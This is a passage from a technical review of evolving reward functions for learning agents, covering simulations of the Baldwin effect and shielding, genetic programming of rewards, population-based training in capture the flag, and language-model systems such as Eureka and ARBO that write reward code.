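In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a simulation to show that learning during an organism's lifetime can speed up evolution. They concluded that in a difficult search, a single learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism, and takes much less time and energy.

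More learning doesn't always speed up evolution, though. Keesing and Stork found in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* that an intermediate amount worked best for a population of networks learning to recognise patterns. In the switch example, if agents could guess without limit or penalty, those with five correct settings would do as well as those with nine, so selection would favour neither.

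### Shielding

Once good behaviour is inborn, the evaluation network matters less to survival. Suppose a mutation makes an agent's evaluation network score the sight of a carnivore as slightly good. In an early generation, the agent learns to approach carnivores and dies, and the mutation disappears with it. In a later generation, agents flee carnivores from birth, so the same mutation does little harm and can spread by chance. Ackley and Littman call this shielding, because a well-adapted action network protects a faulty evaluation network from selection. The evaluation network can then drift towards bad goals while the population continues to thrive.

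With a learning rule like the one Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used, a strong inborn habit of fleeing can last through a short lifetime, though perhaps not a long one, even if a bad evaluation network wrongly punishes the agent every time it flees. The size of each correction depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move it made. This factor is 0.4 if the agent fled with probability 0.6, but only 0.001 if it fled with probability 0.999, which makes each correction 400 times smaller.

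In the Baldwin effect, selection improves the genes for the action network until the agent no longer has to learn the behaviour. This can lead to shielding, in which selection stops correcting the genes for the evaluation network because the agent no longer depends on learning.

A shielded population is at risk if its environment changes. If a new predator arrived that the agents had no inborn tendency to avoid, they would have to learn to avoid it using an evaluation network that had been accumulating errors for generations. A designer who copied that network into a new learner with no inborn habits would have the same problem. A population's high fitness therefore doesn't prove that its reward function is good.

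The evidence for shielding in this simulation comes from a single long run. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped at 2,000 steps, far too early to test for shielding.

### Evolving a critic along with the behaviour it judges

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation did not include a critic. The experimenters decided when an organism had found the right answer and should stop learning, but an animal has to judge this for itself. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) calls the mechanism that makes this judgment a motivation system and argues that part of it must be innate. An animal that learned what to value would need another standard to guide that learning, and if it had learned that standard too, it would need yet another, so at least one standard has to come from evolution.

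Selection can improve this standard only through the behaviour it produces, so the standard and the behaviour have to evolve together. Batali and Grundy point out that the critic's task in Ackley and Littman's simulation was fairly easy because its inputs included health and energy, the quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents no such information.

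Their worlds have 16 states and four actions, and each state has a fitness of −1, 0 or +1. The agent senses only the state's number, written as four binary digits. In small-world, the states form a ring and every action moves the agent one to three places forward. Every fourth state is good, the one after it is bad, and the other two are neutral. In count-flip, an action flips one of the four digits, and fitness depends on how many are 1. In mod-inc, an action moves the agent zero to three places forward, and the fitness values repeat every three states.

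Batali and Grundy evolved populations of 60 agents for 200 generations, choosing parents by an explicit fitness score (the average fitness of all the states an agent reached, including those it reached while still learning). One design had an action network and a critic much like Ackley and Littman's. Its average fitness over ten runs was:

| World | Inborn behaviour only | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
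|---|---|---|---|
| small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world. Batali and Grundy's explanation is that knowledge of which states are good evolves, and each agent learns which actions lead to them. This is useful only if the two tasks are easier than evolving the right action for every state directly. By their measures of difficulty, that was true in small-world but not in the other two. Even in small-world, learning made no significant difference to a second design, in which the agent predicted the critic's response to each action and chose the action with the highest predicted response.

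The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. In one long run of the second design, agents from generation 400 performed better before any learning than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

Another of their experiments is relevant to shielding, although they don't use the term. They stopped agents from inheriting starting behaviour, so each began with random weights in the network that learning changes. Fitness fell, but in the second design the critics agreed with fitness more closely than when agents could inherit good behaviour. Selection did more to improve the critic when agents depended on it, as we would expect from shielding. The experiment shows that inborn behaviour can keep a critic from becoming accurate, but it doesn't show that an accurate critic will later deteriorate.

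### Useful errors

Even where learning helped, the critics were not very accurate. In small-world, the correlation between the critic's output and a state's fitness reached only about 0.7 in the first design. Some of the errors were useful. In one evolved agent, the critic rated states 2, 10 and 14 as good, although they are neutral. From state 12, two of the four actions lead to state 13, which is bad, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. The learning rule treats every outcome as right or wrong, so a critic that rated only good states as good would punish all four actions equally. Because the evolved critic rated state 14 as good, the agent learned to avoid state 13.

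As in Singh and colleagues' experiments, a reward that differs from fitness can compensate for a learner's limitation, but it may not suit a different learner. In Batali and Grundy's third design, the agent predicts which state each action will lead to and tends to choose the action whose predicted state the critic scores highest. One evolved critic scored state 8 at 0.215 but state 4 at only 0.002, though both are good. This did little harm because the agent's prediction network always predicted states from 8 to 15, even when the real next state was lower. If the predictions were accurate, the critic's scores would lead the agent from state 3 to the neutral state 6, which scores 0.003, instead of to state 4.

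Although the prediction network trained directly on what happened in the world, its errors grew slightly over the generations while fitness rose. Batali and Grundy think this is because the early critics were unreliable. Accurate predictions did not help an agent with a bad critic, so selection favoured pairs of networks whose errors worked well together. They call all their conclusions provisional, since they tested only three very simple worlds.

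### Robots with evolved rewards

In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) evolved rewards in physical robots called Cyber Rodents. Three robots shared a field with four obstacles and many battery packs. They had extrinsic rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging from the batteries, and mating, which meant exchanging "genes" (software settings) by infrared. These rewards stayed fixed while the robots evolved intrinsic rewards based on their camera images.

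Adding the two kinds of reward could lead a robot to stare at batteries and never recharge, just as the bonus square kept the forager from eating. Uchibe and Doya instead had each robot maximise its average intrinsic reward while treating the extrinsic rewards as constraints, with minimum levels it had to meet. A robot that stared at batteries without recharging would violate a constraint, however much intrinsic reward it earned.

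The robots evolved intrinsic rewards for seeing batteries and other robots, which encouraged them to approach both. All three had learned to forage after about 130 minutes. A robot that maximised its intrinsic reward without the constraints just wandered around, so the evolved reward was useful only with them. Such constraints only stop an agent from neglecting goals that the designer has listed.

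Selection in this line of work was less natural than in Ackley and Littman's world. In a preliminary paper, Uchibe and Doya (2007) allowed a robot to mate only if it met some of its constraints, and then used fitness values to decide how to change its genes. The population of three robots was also very small. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya addressed both problems in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*. Each of their robots hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it, and the agents evolved their reward functions without explicitly communicating their fitness to one another.

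### What the simulations show about animals

Ackley and Littman's simulation shows that natural selection can produce a critic that guides learning without anyone defining fitness, but it doesn't establish that animals' critics arose this way. Batali and Grundy varied both the world and the design of the agent, and found that how much learning helps depends heavily on each. Nobody knows which of these small worlds is most like the one in which any real animal evolved.

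The Baldwin effect is also less certain in nature than in simulations. *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2009) describes it as a "very plausible, but unproven" biological theory, and adds that its second phase, in which learned traits become genetic, is difficult to reconcile with behaviour controlled by neural networks. In the switch example, each setting an agent can learn has a matching gene. Brains lack this simple correspondence, so a change that is easy to learn might require many mutations at once.

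Shielding, too, may depend on how the simulation stores its genes. Ackley and Littman gave the evaluation network its own set of weights in the genome, so it could deteriorate without affecting inborn behaviour. Batali and Grundy note that in real animals the motivation system is spread across the nervous system, the senses and the body's chemistry. If the same genes affect both what an animal finds rewarding and what it does by instinct, selection for good instincts could also keep its rewards from drifting. Evidence of shielding in nature would have to come from a species that instinctively avoids something harmful even though it finds it rewarding.

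## Genetic search over reward functions

The agents in Ackley and Littman's world bred without anyone scoring them. An engineer usually has a fitness function already and can breed reward functions directly, using fitness to choose the parents. The procedure is:

1. Write each candidate reward function as a genome, which may be a list of numbers or a short program, and generate the first population at random.
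2. Give each candidate to fresh agents, which learn from it for a whole lifetime in several sampled environments.
3. Average those agents' lifetime fitness to get the candidate's score.
4. Select high-scoring parents, recombine and mutate their genomes, and repeat from step 2 with the children.

### What the search costs

Step 2 takes nearly all the time. In Hungry-Thirsty, the gridworld where an agent can't eat while it is thirsty, food and water can occupy two of the four corners in 12 ways, and a lifetime lasts 75,000 steps. Testing a population of 100 reward functions in all 12 layouts for 50 generations would take

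100 × 50 × 12 × 75,000 = 4.5 billion steps

A computer that simulates a million steps a second would finish in an hour and a quarter, while a physical robot that makes ten decisions a second would need 14 years. Adding computers speeds up the search only until all 1,200 lifetimes in a generation run in parallel, because the next generation can't start until those lifetimes have been scored.

Exhaustive search would take fewer steps in this case. Testing each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 candidates once in every layout would take about 2.9 billion steps. But their reward depended only on hunger and thirst, which have four combinations. If it also depended on the agent's position in the six-by-six grid, there would be 144 combinations, and with just two possible rewards for each, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates. No search can test that many, so a genetic search tests a tiny fraction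 of them and concentrates on variations of those that have worked so far.

### Reward functions as evolved programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search to study where rewards come from, not as a method for hard problems. He proposed genetic programming as a more efficient alternative. He used a system called PushGP to evolve reward functions, which were programs that took variables such as hunger and thirst as inputs and returned a number.

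PushGP evolves programs written in Push, which Spector describes in *Genetic Programming with Push* as a language for programs that evolve, with a trivial syntax. A Push program is a sequence of items that the computer works through from left to right. Each data type has its own stack, a pile that the program adds values to and instructions take values from. An instruction that finds too few values on its stack does nothing, so almost any sequence of items will run.

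The following made-up example, with simplified instruction names, gives a reward for Hungry-Thirsty:

```
thirsty  -0.04  *  hungry  -0.01  *  +
```

For an agent both hungry and thirsty, both inputs are 1. The first multiplication leaves −0.04 on the stack, the second leaves −0.01, and the final instruction adds them to give −0.05. If the agent is hungry but not thirsty, the result is −0.01. Singh and colleagues' best function gave a hungry agent these same two rewards.

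A mutation might change −0.04 to −0.06, which increases the penalty for thirst. Another might delete the first item. The first multiplication would then have only one number on the stack and do nothing, and the hungry agent would get −0.05 whether it was thirsty or not. The program would still run, but it would no longer reward drinking, so its agents should eat less and its score should be low. In most programming languages, a random deletion like this would often stop the program from running.

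Niekum compared the evolved rewards with the fitness-based reward and with the best reward from the exhaustive search. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward function than the exhaustive search had. The exhaustive search could try only the values on its grid, while an evolved program can contain any number.

He then added the agent's horizontal and vertical position, which improved the reward function slightly further. The larger search did worse than the two-variable search until about the tenth generation and better afterwards. Position can be useful because food and water are always in corners, so a reward function could discourage an agent from lingering in the middle. Rewarding one particular corner would be useless on average, since food and water can be in different corners in each lifetime.

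Niekum also tested whether irrelevant inputs would hinder the search. He gave the programs two or four "distractor" variables, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and progress slowed relatively little. A program that uses such a variable rewards its agents partly at random, which makes learning harder and should lower the program's score. Random noise is easier to eliminate than an input that happens to correlate with success in the tested environments but not in others. Such an input would raise a program's score, so the search would keep it.

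In a longer paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) name three kinds of problem where searching for a reward function might be particularly useful: when an agent may face any of several environments, when its life is short, and when its environment changes during its life. If the water moves, for example, a Q-learner's estimates of where to walk become wrong, but a penalty for thirst remains just as useful while the agent relearns the route.

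The size of the gains fits this account. In his notes on the paper, the bibliographer William Langdon calls the improvement slight but statistically significant when the environment stays fixed, and larger when it changes or the agents live briefly. He adds that the programs used only ordinary numbers as data, so the search was much like older forms of genetic programming that evolve formulas. PushGP can in principle search all computable functions, but this experiment didn't need most of that range. Niekum hoped that evolved rewards would eventually help agents identify reusable skills and break down much larger problems, but a 36-square grid is too small to test this.

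### Evolving the learner's settings as well

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) restricted the reward search to potential-based shaping rewards. Each candidate also included the learning algorithm's learning rate, discount factor and temperature, which controls how randomly the agent chooses its actions.

With a fixed discount factor, such rewards can't change which policy is best. Niekum deliberately gave up this guarantee because he wanted rewards that define a new, easier problem with a closely related solution.

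Evolving the discount factor also removes some of the protection that shaping provides. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 on its first move or a reward of 2 on its eighth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the larger reward is worth about 0.96, so the agent should take the smaller one. With a discount factor of 0.95, the larger reward is worth about 1.40, so the agent should wait. Shaping preserves the best policy for the evolved discount factor, but that policy may not have the highest fitness.

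Researchers evolve rewards and settings together because each affects how well the other works. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives an example of how easily a designer can misjudge such effects. Elfwing and his colleagues first concluded that two robots could learn to mate only if they had to repeat each action for several time steps. In later experiments, the robots learned without this restriction after the researchers changed the learning algorithm and gave it a finer representation of the robot's state.

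The main simulated test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Elfwing reports that the best evolved solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached robust policies more than 60 times as fast. Because the reward and the settings evolved together, these figures don't isolate the shaping reward's contribution.

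The temperature fell towards zero early in evolution, so the agents almost always took the action they rated highest. A good potential can make this safe by reducing the need to explore. The evolved value of λ, which controls how far back each update spreads credit to earlier moves, was also small. In a related experiment on survival, across 20 simulated evolutionary runs, agents that mated more often had smaller values of λ. Elfwing treats the number of matings as a measure of how good the shaping rewards were and suggests that a reward that correctly scores each move reduces the need to pass credit backwards.

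Elfwing and his colleagues also evolved rewards and settings for a simulated robot that foraged for batteries, then transferred the best solution to a real Cyber Rodent. Learning in the real robot did not differ significantly from learning in simulation. Running the evolutionary search in simulation and only the final round of learning on a robot avoids the years that the search could take in hardware, provided the simulation is accurate enough.

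### Internal rewards in capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards on a much larger scale, for agents playing capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps and saw only the images a player would see.

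Winning is a natural measure of fitness here but a poor reward. Each game lasted 4,500 steps and the agents' discount factor was 0.99, so a win worth 1 added only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the return at the start of a game, and about 0.01 thirty seconds before the end. A baseline agent rewarded only for the result of each game learned nothing.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 events in the game. The middle column below shows Quake's default points, which they used as a hand-written reward for comparison.

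| Event | Default points | Sign of the starting internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent picks up a flag, returns a flag, or tags an opponent without one (three events) | 1 each | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | − |
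| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | 0 | − |

The default points include no penalty when the other team scores. The internal rewards started with the signs shown and random sizes between 0.1 and 10, and evolution then adjusted them to raise the agents' chance of winning.

The search method was population-based training. Thirty agents trained together as teammates and opponents, and each had a skill rating based on its results. The training program periodically compared two agents, using their ratings to estimate the chance that a team of one would beat a team of the other. If the stronger agent's estimated chance reached 70 per cent (a lead of about 74 rating points per player in two-a-side games), the weaker agent copied the stronger one's neural network, internal rewards and learning settings. Each inherited reward or learning setting then had a 5 per cent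 chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent, so a reward would need four increases to double. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again.

Unlike the four-step procedure, population-based training has no recombination, and the copy inherits everything the original agent has learned, whereas Ackley and Littman's offspring had to learn from scratch. Inheriting this learning saves a great deal of computation. Each agent trained for two billion steps, so the population of 30 took about 60 billion. Training a new agent from scratch for every table would have taken 1.2 trillion steps over 20 generations of 30 candidates.

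The disadvantage is that a table's success partly depends on what its agent learned under earlier tables. Beginners may need a large reward for picking up flags, while experts do better without it. An agent that plays well might therefore end up with a table that is useless for training a new agent.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the agent to find out what each component contributed. An agent that used the default points and trained only against copies of itself levelled off below the skill of strong human players. The full agents went well beyond that level, but they also had a varied population, evolved learning settings and a network with two timescales, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards. A fairer test compares two intermediate versions that both used population-based training and the simpler network, but differed in whether they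 kept the default points or evolved their rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the components worked best together.

In a tournament with 40 human participants on maps new to both sides, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The agents' faster reactions and more accurate tagging explain part of this gap, but the agents still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. After six hours of practice on a single map, two professional game testers won consistently by avoiding the routes the agents used most, but they won only a quarter of their games on random maps. The agents' fitness had depended on beating one another on varied maps, and none of those opponents had spent hours studying a single map.

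People had already put capturing a flag on the list of events and given it a positive sign, so evolution only set the size of the reward. Google DeepMind (2019) therefore overstated what evolution did when it described the learned reward as allowing agents to generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag.

### Reward weights for simulated robots

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, also tuned the weights of a hand-written reward. In three of their four simulated tasks, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid each had to travel as far as possible. In the fourth, the humanoid had to stand up from the ground. The reward combined terms for progress, effort and staying alive, and all tasks except the walker's also had a term for impacts.

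AutoRL chose reward weights using a statistical model, without mutation or recombination, although the paper's title refers to evolution. The model predicted how well untested weights would perform and how uncertain each prediction was. After each agent finished training, the search added its result to the model and chose the next weights from those with promising or highly uncertain predictions. This can make better use of a limited number of trials than random changes would, but it works best with few parameters, and these rewards had at most four.

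Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. Faust and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. With SAC, each agent trained for two million steps, so a full search takes two billion. With PPO, a humanoid trained for about 158 million steps, so a full search would take about 158 billion, more than twice as many as the capture-the-flag population used.

Faust and colleagues compared this method with a similar search over hyperparameters that kept the standard reward. Under SAC, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the hyperparameters on all four tasks. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks, but the score on the humanoid travel task was 489 per cent higher. Under PPO, tuning the reward worked better only on the walker and humanoid travel tasks.

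These are the weights that the search found for humanoid travel, with distance as the measure of fitness:

| Term | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Both searches used the same body and fitness measure, but the weight on progress is 2.7 times the weight on impacts with SAC and only about a quarter of it with PPO. The best reward may depend on the learner, or many different weights may work about equally well and each search happened to find one of them. Staying alive has by far the smallest weight in both columns.

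The standing-up task shows why a search needs a fitness measure that can distinguish between failures. Faust and colleagues wanted the humanoid to reach a height of about 1.4 metres, but few agents did. Many stopped at around 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or to rise onto one knee. If fitness were 1 for standing and 0 otherwise, all of these agents would score 0, and the search could not rank an agent on one knee above one lying on the floor. Faust and colleagues therefore used the height the agent reached as the fitness measure.

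With height as fitness, the best SAC agent rose steadily to just above a kneeling position. With the standard multi-term score as fitness, the best SAC agent stood up fully, but then kept falling over and standing up again. Each agent scored well on its fitness measure, but neither did quite what people mean by standing up.

These two projects are now mostly of historical interest. In both, people chose the events or terms, and the search only set their weights. More recent systems use language models to write the reward function itself. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, performs recombination by prompting a language model to combine the best components of several earlier reward functions. *R^2E* (2026) continues this line of work.

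### Lucky winners

The highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as quality, whatever method proposes the candidates, and the effect of luck is easy to underestimate.

Suppose all 100 reward functions in a population lead to an average fitness of 100, but fitness varies from one lifetime to the next with a standard deviation of 20. If the search averages each candidate's fitness over four lifetimes, the averages have a standard deviation of 10, and the highest will typically be about 125. That candidate looks 25 per cent better than average, but in new lifetimes it would average 100 like all the others. With 1,000 candidates, the highest average would be about 132.

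Normally some candidates really are better. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 5, and both merit and luck follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true fitness behind a score x is

100 + (x − 100) × 5² / (5² + 10²)

Only a fifth of any apparent advantage is real. The highest score in this population will be about 128, but the top-scoring candidate will have a true fitness of about 106. The highest true fitness in the population is about 113, and the search has probably not selected that candidate.

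Testing each candidate in 64 lifetimes would reduce the noise to 2.5 and raise the winner's expected true fitness to about 111, but it would take 16 times as many lifetimes. Testing every candidate in four lifetimes and then retesting the top ten in 64 fresh lifetimes each, ignoring their earlier scores, takes 1,040 lifetimes instead of 6,400. The final winner is still chosen for having the highest retest score, so a reliable estimate of its fitness requires a third set of lifetimes.

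Retesting a reward function requires training a new agent with it. Faust and colleagues trained one agent for each set of weights and scored it on 50 attempts at the task. If random variation between training runs and between attempts each had a standard deviation of 20, the average of those 50 attempts would still have a standard deviation of 20.2, because the same trained agent made all of them. Training ten agents and giving each five attempts would reduce it to 6.9.

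How much a lucky training run matters depends on the purpose of the search. Faust and colleagues wanted a good policy, and a policy that came from a lucky run is still good. Someone who wants to reuse the reward function would have to train new agents with it to find out whether it was better than the other candidates. Faust and colleagues also found that tuning rewards produced more high-scoring agents than tuning learning settings did, so its advantage doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

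If a search keeps its best candidate along with the old score, a candidate that scored well by luck may remain a parent for many generations, so it is safer to retest the survivors each time. Niekum plotted the progress of evolution as the best score so far. Such a graph can never go down, and with noisy scores it would rise even if the search picked parents at random. Using the same environments for every candidate removes one source of luck. Hungry-Thirsty has only 12 layouts, so a search can include them all, but in a larger family of environments a fixed sample may favour a reward function that suits only that sample.

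In population-based training, the agents keep playing, so a rating inflated by a lucky streak will come back down. By then, weaker agents may already have copied the lucky agent's rewards.

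## Language models that write and evolve reward code

In Niekum's genetic search, a mutation could delete or change any item in a reward program, and the only test of the change was the fitness of agents trained with the resulting program. A language model can replace this random step while the rest of the outer loop stays the same. Given the simulator's code and a task description, the model writes a reward function as an ordinary program, then revises it using training statistics.

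A language model has an advantage over random mutation because it has trained on text and code. If the simulator has a variable called `fingertip_pos`, the model can write a reward for handling an object that encourages the agent to bring its fingertips close to it. A random search would find that term only by chance. Testing any reward still requires training an agent on it, which can take an hour or more, so the main way for one of these methods to outperform another is to gain more fitness from each training run.

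### One cycle of Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description, some general advice on writing rewards, and the parts of a robot simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions, without any existing reward. GPT-4 then wrote 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crashed, but at least one was very likely to run. If each had a 60 per cent chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about three times in 10,000.

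Here is one first attempt, in simplified notation, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

```
rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
distance_reward = distance_to_nearest_fingertip
total_reward    = rotation_reward + distance_reward
```

The second line has the wrong sign. The agent earns 0.02 when its nearest fingertip is 2 centimetres from the object and 0.10 when it is 10 centimetres away, so it gets more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object.

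Next, PPO trains a simulated hand with each program that runs, and the benchmark's fitness function scores the result. The next prompt contains the best reward function and what Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection, which lists the value of each reward term, and of fitness, at several points during training. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions and the cycle repeats. Revisions of this kind turn the program into:

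```
rotation_reward = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
distance_reward = exp(-10 * distance_to_nearest_fingertip)
spin_penalty    = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5, otherwise 0
total_reward    = 0.5 * rotation_reward + 0.3 * distance_reward
                  - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

GPT-4 changed a number in the first term, replaced the formula in the second and added a third term. Getting closer now increases the reward, since the distance term is 0.37 at 10 centimetres and 0.82 at 2.

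The reflection matters because a fitness score shows that a reward works badly but not why. In the first program, an object with a rotation error of 0.3 earns only 0.0025 for its rotation, which the distance term easily outweighs. A list of values would show the rotation term stuck near 0. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness values, the average score fell by 28.6 per cent on their nine tasks in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single round of 32.

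For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, a total of 400 training runs. They compared the resulting rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the benchmark tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 tasks in Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands, or 83 per cent of the 29 tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52 per cent.

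The learning settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka had 400 training runs to improve the same fitness score used in the comparison, while the people who wrote the other rewards may have stopped once theirs worked. Human-written rewards are also not a very strong baseline. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 89 per cent of practitioners called their own rewards suboptimal.

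People and the model seem to have different strengths in designing rewards. On a selection of Bi-DexHands tasks, a search that started from the human-written reward outperformed both that reward and a search from scratch, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

### Screening candidates before training

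One way to reduce the number of training runs is to reject or repair bad reward functions before training on them. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages for a robot that crosses a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people.

The first stage involves no training. The researchers had recorded ten routes in each of 100 scenes. Simple rules rank the ten routes, putting success first, progress second and avoiding collisions third. Each candidate reward also ranks them, by the total reward they would have earned, and its score is the rank correlation

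ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of routes and d is the difference between a route's two ranks. With ten routes, a candidate that swaps the best two and otherwise agrees with the rules scores 0.99. One that swaps the best and the worst scores 0.02. Eight candidates evolve in this way for ten generations, each of which takes only minutes on an ordinary processor.

In the second stage, each of the eight candidates trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the candidate based on the results. This cycle runs 16 times per candidate. The 128 short trainings total about a million steps, a tenth of one full training. Only the third stage uses full trainings of ten million steps, with three rounds per candidate, or 24 trainings in all.

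| Reward | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.35 | 7.88 | 2.77 |
| Eureka | 86.71 | 10.03 | 3.26 |
| CARD | 91.35 | 6.12 | 2.53 |
| EvoNav, stage 1 | 90.11 | 7.60 | 2.60 |
| EvoNav, stages 1 and 2 | 92.93 | 5.85 | 1.35 |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.22 | 4.47 | 2.31 |

Most of EvoNav's gain came before any full training. The 24 full trainings added 0.29 points to the success rate, less than the reported spread of about 0.6. They cut collisions by 1.4 points, but timeouts rose by a point. The whole search took 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD, a rival method that also filters candidates before training. EvoNav used ten times as much language-model text as CARD, at a cost of 21 cents.

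Eureka's reward did worse than the hand-written one on this task. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120B instead of GPT-4, and the choice of model affects the results. In a separate comparison with a weaker baseline, EvoNav's success rate ranged from 86.2 to 91.2 per cent across five language models.

### Making more use of past trainings

Eureka carries only the best reward from the latest round into the next prompt, so after a bad round the search continues from a worse reward than one it had already found. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards so far in a pool and divides the writing among three roles, each with its own prompt. The Explorer reads two rewards from the pool and proposes terms unlike theirs. The Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best reward, such as rescaling a term so large that the others have little effect. The Evolver combines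 two rewards. In the second round, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates. By the fifth, it writes none, and the Guardian and Evolver write eight each.

With 80 training runs per task and Qwen3-Max as the language model, R2E had the highest average score on all six Isaac Gym tasks in the comparison and on eight from Bi-DexHands. The Isaac Gym results use a scale on which the human-written reward scores 1 and an agent rewarded directly with the task's fitness measure scores 0. R2E averaged 2.49, RF-Agent 2.15 and Eureka 1.46, but one task, opening a cabinet, accounts for most of the difference. The human-written reward's raw score on that task was only 0.123, so R2E's perfect 1.0 becomes 8.1 when scaled. Without the cabinet task, R2E averages 1.36, RF-Agent 1.26 and Eureka 1.13.

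Performance depended heavily on the size of the pool. In a two-handed task called Pen, agents trained with the final reward succeeded 82 per cent of the time with a pool of three, 90 per cent with a pool of five and 56 per cent with a pool of 16. Chang and colleagues think a large pool lets mediocre rewards become parents. A fixed split between the roles also did worse than the changing one, at 73 per cent.

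Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, go further and keep every candidate. They examined a tree search on seven Bi-DexHands tasks and found that 77 per cent of the 684 candidates were trained but neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt.

ARBO, a system by Li and colleagues, gives a language-model agent a folder with the code, score, training curves and error messages of every earlier candidate reward. The agent searches these files with ordinary programming tools, decides which to read, and keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong. It can't edit the records or start training runs. It follows a fixed schedule for when to refine the best reward and when to start afresh, because Li and colleagues expected an unconstrained agent to keep refining its current best.

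On ten Bi-DexHands tasks, with 128 training runs each and the same language model for every method, ARBO reached an average success rate of 91.8 per cent. Eureka was the best of five competing methods at 79.2 per cent, and agents rewarded only for success reached 1.4 per cent. After 64 training runs, ARBO had already exceeded the final scores of all five competing methods.

ARBO's advantage was largest where the fitness measure gives little guidance. In a simulated power grid that an agent must keep running for four weeks, ARBO scored 192.8 per cent above the average of the other methods, most of which didn't complete any test scenario. In traffic-signal control, where delays are visible at every step, ARBO did slightly worse. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, which reduced the gain by an average of 57.7 per cent on the power grid but only 6 per cent on traffic.

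ARBO reads about 177,000 tokens for each candidate, compared with 4,000 for Eureka. Training a candidate on these tasks takes an hour on average, so the extra reading can easily save more time than it takes. The extra reading requires a capable language model, though, and one without step-by-step reasoning gained almost nothing from it.

Eureka was the strongest competing method in Li and colleagues' study but the weakest automated method on Chang and colleagues' Isaac Gym tasks. The two studies used different tasks and language models, and Li and colleagues ran Eureka with four candidates per round instead of 16. A method's rank in one study is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in another.

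### When the reward isn't the obstacle

A better reward can't always make up for missing information. In the gridworld with the hidden worm, Sorg and colleagues' best reward achieved only about two-thirds of what an adequate memory provided. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) therefore searches over observations and rewards together. Its system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one program that turns the simulator's raw state into the numbers the agent observes and another that computes the agent's reward.

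Each search tries 30 pairs of programs and trains an agent with each pair from three random starting points. An archive keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, so that the search preserves a variety of designs. The five tasks are three gridworlds of increasing difficulty, a four-legged robot that must recover from shoves, and a robot arm that must follow a moving point.

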